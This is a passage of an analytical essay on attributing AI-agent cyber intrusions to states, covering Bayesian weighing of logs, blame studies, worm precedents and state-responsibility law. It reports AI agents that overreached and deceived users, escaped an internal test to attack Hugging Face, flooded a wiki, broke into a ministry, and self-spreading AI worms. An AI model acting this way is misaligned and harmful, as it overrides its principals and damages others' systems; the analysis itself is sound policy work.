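| Likelihood of the logs if they are hard to forge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| *Result* | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood of the logs if a guilty state could produce them | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
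| *Result* | 0.48 | under 0.01 | 0.51 |

A record's weight as evidence depends on how easily a guilty party could have produced it. If the logs are hard to forge, they are 90 times as probable under an undirected act as under state direction, which nearly settles the matter. If a guilty state had a 0.3 chance of producing the same logs, they are only three times as probable, and the ministry is left with almost even odds.

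### What a guilty state would have to fake

A state that ordered the attack through the developer might only need to replace the order in its records with an innocent task. The agent really would have contacted the ministry at 02:14, so genuine logs would match the ministry's to the second. Matching times and addresses show whose agent it was, but they are about equally likely whether or not anybody ordered the attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about DNA, which may show who left a trace at a crime scene but not whether that person committed the crime.

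The hackers behind Olympic Destroyer only had to copy a header from an existing file. Other records would take far more work to forge. To fake the evidence in the Hugging Face case, someone would have had to fabricate months of agents' messages, matching files in an outside company's storage, and about 1,300 transcripts consistent enough to satisfy METR's researchers.

Investigators should also ask who could have altered a record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of them, but it did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs in any. For now, a person with access to the developer's servers is a more plausible forger than the agent.

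Multiplying the likelihoods, as in the example, assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed. This assumption has misled courts. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million, although shared genes or surroundings might make both deaths more likely. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

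A state that plans a cover story has reason to fake several pieces of evidence together. If, as another illustration, a guilty state prepares a cover story 30 percent of the time, it always keeps the agent busy, avoids profit and produces the logs in those cases, and it never produces the logs otherwise. If the first evidence still has an overall probability of 0.5 under state direction, the probability of the logs given both state direction and that evidence is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The probability of an undirected act then falls from 0.51 to about 0.35, and state direction is again the more likely explanation, at 0.65.

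*An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) describes a formal reasoning tool that lets an analyst model an attacker who leaves false clues in malware to implicate a third party. But such tools still need a source for their likelihoods. *ARCANE* (2026), which tries to recognise the same attacker across campaigns, uses a fixed formula that turns a score of zero into a likelihood of 0.50 and a perfect score into 0.95. Public data is so scarce that ARCANE's evaluation relies on eight simulated state hacking groups.

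### Where the priors could come from

Before the summer of 2026, investigators might have given an undirected attack a prior probability close to zero. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face intrusion now refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". A prior of exactly zero would be a mistake in any case, because no amount of evidence can raise it.

The prior is much harder to set, because the ministry needs to know what share of intrusions like the one it is investigating happened without a human order. The published incidents show that such intrusions occur, but are a poor guide to how often. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the disclosed incidents they reviewed cannot show how common such behaviour is. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, the company's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples. OpenAI has said reviewing all its logs of agent activity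 will take months.

Companies also choose what to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written on a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI responded that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside the law's definition.

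Counting more incidents would not solve this problem. Of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. Another 18 are the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in METR's own tests.

The UK AI Security Institute published how many tests it ran, but its figures give only the share of runs that went wrong when developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. The ministry needs the share of intrusions that were undirected, which also depends on how many agents are running worldwide and how many attacks people order.

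These records could undercount or overcount undirected acts. Developers miss or withhold some of these acts, which lowers the count. But states do not announce their covert operations, and if a state passed off an attack as an accident, the records would wrongly list it as undirected.

Investigators can also consider a suspect's past behaviour and interests, although other attackers may take advantage of this. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often. The model doesn't include AI agents, but the same reasoning suggests that frequent attacks by AI agents that nobody directed would make every state a less likely suspect,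 so states could attack with less risk of being blamed.

When nobody can agree on a prior, investigators can try several and see whether the conclusion changes. The following table repeats the original calculation, which treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, for different prior probabilities that the AI acted autonomously. The remaining probability is split equally between state and criminal direction.

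| Illustrative prior for an undirected act | Final probability if the logs are hard to forge | Final probability if a guilty state had a 0.3 chance of producing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

If the logs are hard to forge, even a sceptic who starts with a 0.01 probability that the act was undirected ends up thinking it probably was. If they are easier to forge, the conclusion depends largely on the starting probability, and two governments could look at the same logs and reasonably disagree.

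### The costs of the two errors

The ministry's government can blame a state for an act that nobody ordered, or excuse a state that gave the order. Investigators have made both kinds of mistake about human hackers. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the US Defense Department discovered intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2016, a supposedly lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 initially got the blame for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's servers, but US authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him as cover.

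How much proof a government should demand depends on how harmful it would be to punish an innocent party or excuse a guilty one. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 if the target is innocent, so it should retaliate only if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*. A defender that excuses a guilty state gives up *y*, so the more harmful that error is, the less proof the defender needs.

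In the ministry's case, the probability of state direction was 0.64 before the developer's logs arrived. If *y* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.6, so the government should retaliate. If *y* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so it should wait. These values are also illustrative. A government would set different ones for different measures, because wrongly asking a state for an explanation does much less damage than wrongly punishing it.

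A wrong accusation carries another risk when the attacker is an AI agent. While the government punishes a state that gave no order, the developer may leave the fault in its model or its tests uncorrected, and the agent could attack again. But a government that insists on near certainty lets guilty states escape punishment whenever they can create some doubt. Baliga and colleagues find that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. They also find that a defender able to commit to a policy in advance may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

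### How people divide blame between a person and an AI

Officials and voters do not usually calculate probabilities. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people divide responsibility for a harm among an AI, its user and its developer. British and American participants read a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on questions such as how much it had caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

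In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants scored the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss. In the second, with about 160 participants, the researchers varied how much the AI decided.

| Version of the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
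| The user orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Whether the user had ordered the hacking made a large difference. Whether the AI had also chosen its own goal made almost none.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants held the person mainly responsible even when the AI had ordered the crime, so they did not treat the AI's instruction as much of an excuse. When the AI had asked only for money, the person's score for causing the loss was about 92 and the AI's was below 30.

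The fourth experiment added a developer that had either ignored warnings from its safety tests or failed to run the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. When the user had made an innocent request, adding the developer significantly reduced the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version with an innocent request, the user's score for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. Describing more parts of the chain may therefore make the person at its start look less responsible.

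These ratings of fictional stories may not predict what people would do in a real dispute. The stories also involve no foreign state, and each begins with an investigation that has already confirmed what happened. A public hearing about the ministry's break-in would have to decide whether to believe that account. If it did, the second experiment suggests that blame for whoever launched the agent would drop sharply. Carro and Lagnado did not test a user who gives a vague instruction while expecting the AI to break the law, so their results don't show how people would judge an official who did the same.

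## Self-propagating malware that outran its authors

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user much less when the AI had come up with the crime. Courts and governments have been less lenient with people who write worms, which also act without anyone directing each step. Some worms went further than their writers seem to have intended, and judges and ministers had to decide whether that excused the writers. Their decisions are the closest precedent for harm that an AI agent causes without anyone ordering it.

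### How a worm spreads

A worm finds another machine it can reach, exploits a weakness to get in, copies itself and starts the copy, which then does the same. The author decides in advance which weaknesses the worm exploits and how it searches for machines. After release, the copies are on strangers' computers, often in other countries, and the author usually has no way to delete them.

If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one infection becomes 64 after an hour, 4,096 after two hours and 262,144 after three. An author who notices a mistake within the first hour might still warn the owners one by one, but after three hours there would be far too many to contact.

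Growth slows when the worm starts to run out of new machines. Suppose that *V* machines are vulnerable, *I* of them are already infected, and each copy reaches *r* vulnerable machines an hour. The number of new infections per hour is then roughly

r × I × (1 − I ÷ V).

The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. The author can influence *r* through the code but has to guess *V*, which depends on how many owners have installed security updates and how their networks connect.

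### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor network security was. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies would slow a machine down and reveal the worm, so it first checked whether a computer already had a copy. But programmers could protect their machines by programming them to falsely answer yes. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

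Morris underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. If other copies query a machine 70 times a day, the machine gains ten extra copies a day, and these send out their own queries, so the rate keeps rising. He expected routine shutdowns to clear the copies, but computers typically shut down only every week or two. Even at a constant rate, a machine would have 70 extra copies after a week.

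Machines crashed around the country. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The *New York Times* named him within three days, after an acquaintance accidentally revealed his initials to a reporter.

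A jury convicted Morris under a 1986 US law against anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes at least $1,000 in losses. He argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the losses. The appeal court disagreed, partly because an earlier version of the law had stated a mental requirement for both access and damage, and Congress had kept only the one for access. Morris plainly intended the access, since he had programmed the worm to guess passwords on computers where he had no account. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The legal scholar Orin Kerr cites *United States v. Sablan* (1996), in which another appeal court rejected the argument that the law required intent to cause damage.

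### Stuxnet and WannaCry

Stuxnet's developers took more care than Morris to limit the harm. They wanted to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection, so they designed the worm to spread through USB drives and local networks. It interfered with machinery only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm had an expiry date in June 2012.

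Stuxnet still spread beyond its target. Researchers discovered it in June 2010, and by late September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 40 percent outside Iran. Most of their owners suffered little harm.

Investigators already suspected a government, but the public attribution came from people who knew about the operation. In June 2012 the *New York Times*, citing officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that a programming error had let it out of Natanz. Neither government has officially acknowledged this. In 2016 James Cartwright, a retired American general, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators looking into the leak.

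WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It got into machines using EternalBlue, a leaked NSA hacking tool. A fix for the underlying flaw had been available for months (The Hacker News, 2026). Within days WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments.

The worm stopped spreading largely by luck. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and shut down if it got an answer. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to track the infections and unintentionally shut down most of the copies. The worm's creators may have meant this check to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request. Registering the address could not recover files that were already encrypted, and it stopped only the copies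 that could reach the address.

Three days after the outbreak, researchers noticed that an early version of WannaCry shared code with the Lazarus Group's malware. Shared code alone was weak evidence because code can be copied, as Olympic Destroyer would show the following year. The US government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. The September 2018 criminal complaint against the North Korean programmer accused over the Sony attack also covered WannaCry. It connected the attacks through email accounts, social media accounts and servers as well as code, and this combined evidence was much harder to explain away as copying.

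The authors' motive is less certain. They collected only about $140,000 in ransom, perhaps because they were incompetent extortionists, released the worm too early, or were not mainly after money.

### NotPetya

NotPetya was also supposed to look like ransomware. The Justice Department's indictment of six GRU officers, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), is the most detailed official account. It alleges that the officers broke into the update system for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to send tax information to the government. In April 2017 they added code to an update that collected the official identification numbers of the organisations using the program. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, they used the same channel to deliver NotPetya for just over three hours. The malware encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin,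 but victims who paid could not get their files back.

The attackers could therefore choose where NotPetya started, but had far less control over where it went next. It searched each network for more machines and spread to them using stolen passwords or, failing that, flaws in Windows. About two hours after the first delivery, it reached Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another infected organisation. Heritage Valley lost access to its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

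The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Among foreign companies, the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. According to the indictment, the attack cost FedEx about $400 million and an American drug manufacturer more than $500 million. CyberScoop reported estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. Some victims had to argue with their insurers over whether the attack counted as an act of war.

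Prosecutors allege that the officers celebrated afterwards. This suggests they were pleased with the operation, but it does not show that they expected to hit a hospital in Pennsylvania.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days and, according to the German broadcaster DW, linked the attack to the hackers who had struck the country's power grid. Britain's NCSC cited signs of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", as quoted in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*. Those signs suggest a capable organisation but do not identify it. The indictment accuses named officers of writing parts of the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked British intelligence, the Ukrainian authorities and companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter for their help. Russia denied responsibility, and no court has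 tested the allegations.

### Release as the wrongful act

The four cases differ greatly in how long public attribution took and what followed.

| Worm | First major public attribution | Delay | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | A newspaper names the author | 3 days from release | Conviction, probation and a fine |
| Stuxnet | A newspaper names the United States and Israel | 2 years from discovery | No official acknowledgement |
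| WannaCry | The US government blames North Korea | 7 months from the outbreak | Charges against a programmer in 2018 |
| NotPetya | Britain and the United States jointly blame Russia's military | Nearly 8 months from release | Charges against six officers in 2020 |

Britain and the United States attributed NotPetya to Russia on 15 February 2018, but neither claimed that Russia had wanted to harm every victim. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* describes Ukrainian organisations as the primary targets and says that the malware's "indiscriminate design" caused it to spread further. It blames Russia for a "reckless release". The White House likewise called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Both governments treated the decision to release NotPetya as the wrong, and its spread beyond Ukraine as making that wrong worse.

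The indictment also does not treat the foreign damage as an accident. Prosecutors wrote that the officers acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties" and that NotPetya "was designed to spread to connected networks". This wording matters because they charged the officers with intentional damage, while the version of the law used against Morris did not require intent to cause damage. Someone who deliberately releases destructive software that copies itself across networks cannot easily claim that damage to the next network was unintended.

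These statements are limited as legal precedents. *Morris* interprets one American criminal statute and does not address when a state is responsible. The British and American statements were political attributions and did not identify a rule of international law that Russia had broken. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) notes that of the governments that blamed Russia, only the United States threatened consequences. But if the allegations are correct, legal attribution is fairly simple. Military officers are state organs, so nobody would have to show that Russia had effective control over outsiders.

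Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of machines outside its target country, Iran, but governments did not jointly accuse anyone as they did over NotPetya. One explanation is that it did no damage outside Iran. Another is that many of the governments that might have complained were allies of the suspected authors. Whether governments condemn a reckless release may therefore depend on who released the worm as well as on the harm.

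### Self-spreading malware that uses language models

Malware authors have begun to combine self-copying with language models, though no model planned the spread in the two cases described here. Google has described an experimental program that uses a model to rewrite its own code to avoid detection and tries to copy itself to other drives. In February 2026 researchers found worm-like code in packages on NPM, a public library of software. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* reports that the code spread with stolen credentials and also interfered with programmers' AI assistants.

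*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The researchers tested it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. Over seven days, it spread to an average of 62 percent of them without human input, through as many as seven generations of copies. It would presumably spread less on a well-defended network. The team has not released the code.

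In October 2026 Anthropic warned that smaller models might soon be able to spread between household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat* reports that the company had demonstrated only parts of this process. A very large model running elsewhere installed a small one on a series of simulated devices that had been left open, but no small model completed the whole process alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) says such a worm would probably take days to copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every three days, the worm would reach 262,144 devices in 54 days, compared with three hours in the earlier example. Defenders would have more time to respond, but they could not stop the worm by shutting down a central system.

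Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic's system was "not like a worm or a virus", partly because it divided a model between devices. He expects AI to take over work that malware writers used to do by hand, such as adapting malware to new kinds of device, and thinks this will mainly change the costs of attack and defence.

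### Where the analogy fails for AI agents

The analogy works well when someone deliberately launches an agent to break into other people's systems. Nicolas Papernot, who led the laboratory study, said in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that an AI worm can replicate by itself, "but it is launched by a human". That person may not know which machines it will reach or how it will get in, but Morris didn't know every machine his worm would reach either. Under the reasoning that governments applied to NotPetya, releasing something that will foreseeably spread to strangers' systems is enough to attribute the harm to whoever released it.

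Evidence of the launch may also survive when no human takes part in the attacks. In November 2026 Google described a group of agents that compared web applications before and after security updates to work out what the updates had fixed, then attacked sites that might not have installed them. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), nobody had to approve each attack. But the attacker had left a server exposed, with comments in Russian and a label marking the models' access keys as being for "auto-exploitation". The system was not a worm, and someone could have faked the Russian comments, but the label is good evidence of what the operator wanted.

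The analogy is weaker when an agent chooses means its operator did not expect. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its own attacks, but the researchers had given it the goal of spreading. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was given only a research task. Launching an agent to look up health spending is not obviously reckless, so an accuser would have to show that the operator should have foreseen a break-in.

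Whether an operator could have foreseen a break-in depends partly on scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one research task in 1,000 leads to a break-in. A consulting firm that runs a single task has little reason to expect one. A developer that runs 10,000 tasks should expect about ten, and its chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. As companies disclose more incidents, it becomes harder for a large operator to claim that it could not have known.

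Other agents escape without anyone deciding to release them. Morris chose to put his worm on the internet, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. OpenAI chose only to run the test, so the most natural complaint is that it failed to contain the agents. This is closer to a laboratory losing a dangerous sample. The laboratory may be as responsible for the harm as an attacker would be, but its fault is carelessness.

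The rule in *Morris* does not help much when nobody intended unauthorised access. The court could ignore whether Morris intended damage because he clearly intended to get into other people's computers. It also noted that Congress had not wanted to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The consulting firm in the health ministry example intended only to compare hospital budgets. On the court's reading of the law, prosecutors would struggle to show that the firm intentionally accessed the ministry's server, even though the firm's agent did more to get in than some worms do.

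Agents can also be easier to stop than worms. If a worm like Guan and colleagues' escaped, it would run on machines it had captured, so a model provider would have no account to suspend. An agent that depends on its developer's servers can usually be shut down, so its operator may have to decide a second time, once there are signs of trouble, whether to let it run. OpenAI's staff faced such a decision two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when they saw no need to stop a test run that had set off an alert. Letting agents continue after such a warning resembles releasing a worm more than starting the test did.

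## When an AI's conduct counts as the act of a state

To hold another state responsible, an injured state that can show someone released an agent recklessly must also show that the release, or the break-in that followed, was the other state's act under international law. This is easier when the accused are military officers, as in the NotPetya case, but the operators of AI agents are more often companies, contractors or unidentified people.

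The main rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. These are separate conditions. A ministry's letter to a foreign hospital is an act of the state but breaches no obligation. If a gang steals the hospital's records, the theft is a crime, but it is not an act of the state merely because the gang lives in that state. Failing to act also counts as conduct, so a state can be responsible for what its officials neglected to do.

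The injured state does not always have to prove damage or intent. Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a breach is enough even when nobody suffers an injury. Pacholska (2022) writes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that the mental state of the people who acted is in principle irrelevant. Particular obligations may require more; genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. The Articles contain no standard of proof, so the following analysis assumes that investigators already know who ran the agent.

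### Whose conduct counts

Four of the Articles identify the people whose conduct may count as a state's, and Article 7 deals with those who exceed their orders.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | What happens if they exceed their orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state, such as ministries, courts, police and armed forces | Still the state's act if they acted in an official capacity (Article 7) |
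| 5 | Others who exercise governmental authority that the law gives them, such as a private company's prison guards | Still the state's act if they acted in that capacity (Article 7) |
| 8 | Private persons acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Often not the state's act, because Article 7 does not apply |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | The state's act only as far as the state adopts it |

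An official's rank makes no difference under Article 4. Domestic law usually shows which bodies are state organs, but a government cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that acts as one.

Without Article 7, a state could escape blame by producing an order that its officers had supposedly disobeyed. The rule does not cover purely private conduct. A soldier who rents an AI agent with his own money and uses it to rob a foreign shop in his spare time does not act for his state. If he uses his unit's servers and passwords, the theft is much harder to call private.

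The standard example of adoption under Article 11 is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants were not acting for Iran when they took the building, but Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this made the continuing occupation Iran's act, though praise alone would not have been enough.

The difference between state organs and private actors decides most cases involving AI. Suppose that an intelligence officer and a consulting firm under contract to the intelligence service each ask an AI agent to find out, from public sources, when the health ministry will publish its budget. Both agents break into the ministry. The break-in by the officer's agent is an act of the state, even if his orders forbade any intrusion. To attribute the break-in by the firm's agent to the state, the ministry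 has to show that the service instructed, directed or controlled it, even if both break-ins left identical server logs.

### How much control is enough

Article 8 does not define control, and international courts have disagreed about it. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel group, but the ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

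The court used the same test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case in 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had paid and supplied these forces, but the court did not attribute the killings to Serbia because it found no proof that the state had instructed or controlled the massacre. The court did find that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide.

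The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied a looser test, called overall control, in its 1999 appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Under this test, a state answers for an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its general military activity. The state need not have ordered a particular crime. For a lone individual or an unorganised crowd, the tribunal still required specific instructions. The tribunal was deciding whether the war was international. The ICJ later accepted that overall control might suit that purpose, but rejected it for state responsibility because it made states answerable for too much.

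Suppose an intelligence service pays a well-organised group of hackers, lends them AI agents and meets them monthly to agree on general types of target. One of the agents then breaks into another country's health ministry. Under the overall control test, the break-in is probably the state's act, if a test designed for armed groups applies to hackers at all. Under the effective control test, the ministry would have to show that the service controlled this particular break-in. AI makes that harder, because the hackers can let the agent choose the target, method and time, and no one at the service may ever have controlled the operation.

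Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, treats "instructions", "direction" and "control" as three separate standards, any one of which is sufficient to attribute conduct to a state. This reading would remove part of this difficulty. The commission's commentary describes the three terms as alternatives, but doesn't define them and then uses direction and control as synonyms. James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the Articles, thought that courts had treated direction and control as one standard. Mačák replies that Crawford cited no cases to support this.

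The 2007 judgment considered instructions separately from effective control, so Mačák has good reason to treat instructions as a separate standard. It is less clear what direction adds. The term might cover a state that steers a group over time without ordering or controlling each operation.

People can give an AI agent an instruction and then control almost nothing that follows. If an intelligence officer had told the most prolific hacker in the Cairn campaign to steal a company's customer data, the state would have instructed the theft, even if neither of them watched the agents work. If control were the only standard, the state could use the agents' autonomy as a defence. Mačák considers the existing control test too strict, and also wants the law to deal with states that instigate an attack without ordering it.

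A private group can depend so completely on a state that the law treats it as an organ of that state. The state then answers for what the group does in that role, including what it does against orders. The ICJ has set this threshold very high, and neither the contras nor the Bosnian Serb forces met it.

### Tool, organ or independent actor

All of these rules are about people. In 2001 the commission assumed that human beings carry out a state's acts. Lawyers disagree about how to treat harm that no human chose. Most of them write about autonomous weapons, but their arguments also apply to an AI agent that breaks into a computer.

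Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that an AI system remains a tool however independently it works, and that using it is the conduct of whoever deploys it. When soldiers deploy a system as part of their work, its actions are the acts of their state, even if nobody intended or could have predicted them. She warns that states could otherwise avoid responsibility by blaming software that nobody can explain.

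Boutin reaches the same result in most cases, but by looking for human conduct that helped cause the breach. The operator's conduct is enough if they really control the system. But an air defence system may fire before its operator can intervene, and an official may have no real ability to question a computer's recommendation. In such cases Boutin relies instead on the conduct of the commanders or politicians who decided to use the system. She has doubts about a hypothetical future AI so independent that its link to any human decision would be too weak.

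Gaeta has the better argument under current law. The commission's commentary rejects factual causation as the basis of attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports led to the attribution rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causes. Gaeta also thinks Boutin is inconsistent. If a commander's decision to switch on an air defence system is closely enough connected to the strike, it is hard to see why a decision to deploy a more independent system would not be.

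Her own account still requires that somebody deployed the system. That is easy to establish for a missile launched an hour ago, but harder for an agent that copied itself to foreign servers last year and now pursues a task nobody set.

Boutin considers treating her hypothetical AI as an actor under the state's instructions, direction or control, which would bring it within Article 8. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) therefore wrongly reports that she absolves the state in this situation. However, she dislikes treating the AI as an actor because it suggests that AI systems could have moral agency or legal personality.

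It could also let a state argue that its AI had gone beyond its instructions and that the harm was not the state's act, an argument the state does not have if the AI is its officers' tool. Boutin thinks Article 7 could cover an AI that exceeds its orders, but Gaeta points out that Article 7 does not extend to actors who come under Article 8.

Pacholska's proposal avoids this drawback by treating fully autonomous weapons like state organs. She means weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and that nobody can stop once they engage a target. In her example, villagers fleeing an armed group at night carry machetes for protection. When they approach a military base, its autonomous defence system mistakes them for attackers and fires.

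Pacholska thinks existing law makes the state responsible, because a commander decided to use the weapon. But she considers it unfair that a commander who deployed a properly tested weapon might face disciplinary or criminal charges when it malfunctions. If the weapon itself counted as a state agent, lawyers could attribute the attack to the state without relying on the commander's wrongdoing.

She presents this as a suggestion for future law, but it may not be necessary. As she explains, state responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt, so a court could attribute the commander's decision to the state without finding that the commander committed a crime. An injured state also does not have to identify who launched the weapon if everyone who could have done so worked for the same state.

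In another version of her example, the commander asks sentries to check, they confirm that the villagers look hostile, and he orders the system to fire. The attack is equally attributable to the state, but Pacholska argues that the state may have breached no rule if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Gaeta, however, thinks such mistakes do not excuse an attack on civilians. When an AI agent causes harm, a state may likewise have a better chance of disputing the breach than the attribution.

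Pacholska and Verfassungsblog both assume that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a report that Ukraine tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. Even if the report is correct, a drone that finds its own targets cannot necessarily change its own rules, so it might not meet Pacholska's definition.

Gaeta describes a 2013 proposal that the law should recognise autonomous programs as state agents and require signatures in their code to show whether they were civil or military. This might help with operations that a state is willing to acknowledge, but a state that wanted to deny an attack would leave the signature out.

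The legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers the question unsettled. In a passage that Verfassungsblog quotes, he writes that state responsibility will depend on "the final conclusion of this question of the nature of AI". He argues that AI systems may eventually escape human control so thoroughly that they need legal personality, and that it would then be problematic to hold an owner responsible for actions the owner neither knew of nor controlled. He also suggests that a state could make an AI system its organ, because Article 4 refers to domestic law.

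Giving an AI legal personality would not settle whether a state is responsible for its conduct. Companies are legal persons, and a state still answers for a company that acts on its instructions. Responsibility does not always require knowledge either, since a state answers for its organs even when its leaders do not know what those organs are doing. The wording of Article 4 gives some support to Lee's point about domestic law, although, according to Verfassungsblog, the commission had only human organisations in mind. In any case, few governments would voluntarily accept responsibility for every mistake an AI makes.

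Verfassungsblog argues that existing law can deal with today's systems through the people who deploy them, or through a state's separate duty to prevent harm. It accepts that Lee may one day be right about an AI whose connection to any state is doubtful.

### Five agents at the health ministry

Whether the break-in at the health ministry counts as a state's act depends on who ran the agent. If a foreign army's cyber unit told its agent to map the network from outside, and the agent went in and copied the staff records, the break-in is the foreign state's act, because the unit is a state organ and was doing its job. Article 7 covers people who exceed their orders, not software, but this makes no difference if the agent is the unit's tool. The rule may be stricter in an armed conflict, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a warring state responsible for all acts of its armed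 forces. Some lawyers think this includes what soldiers do in a private capacity.

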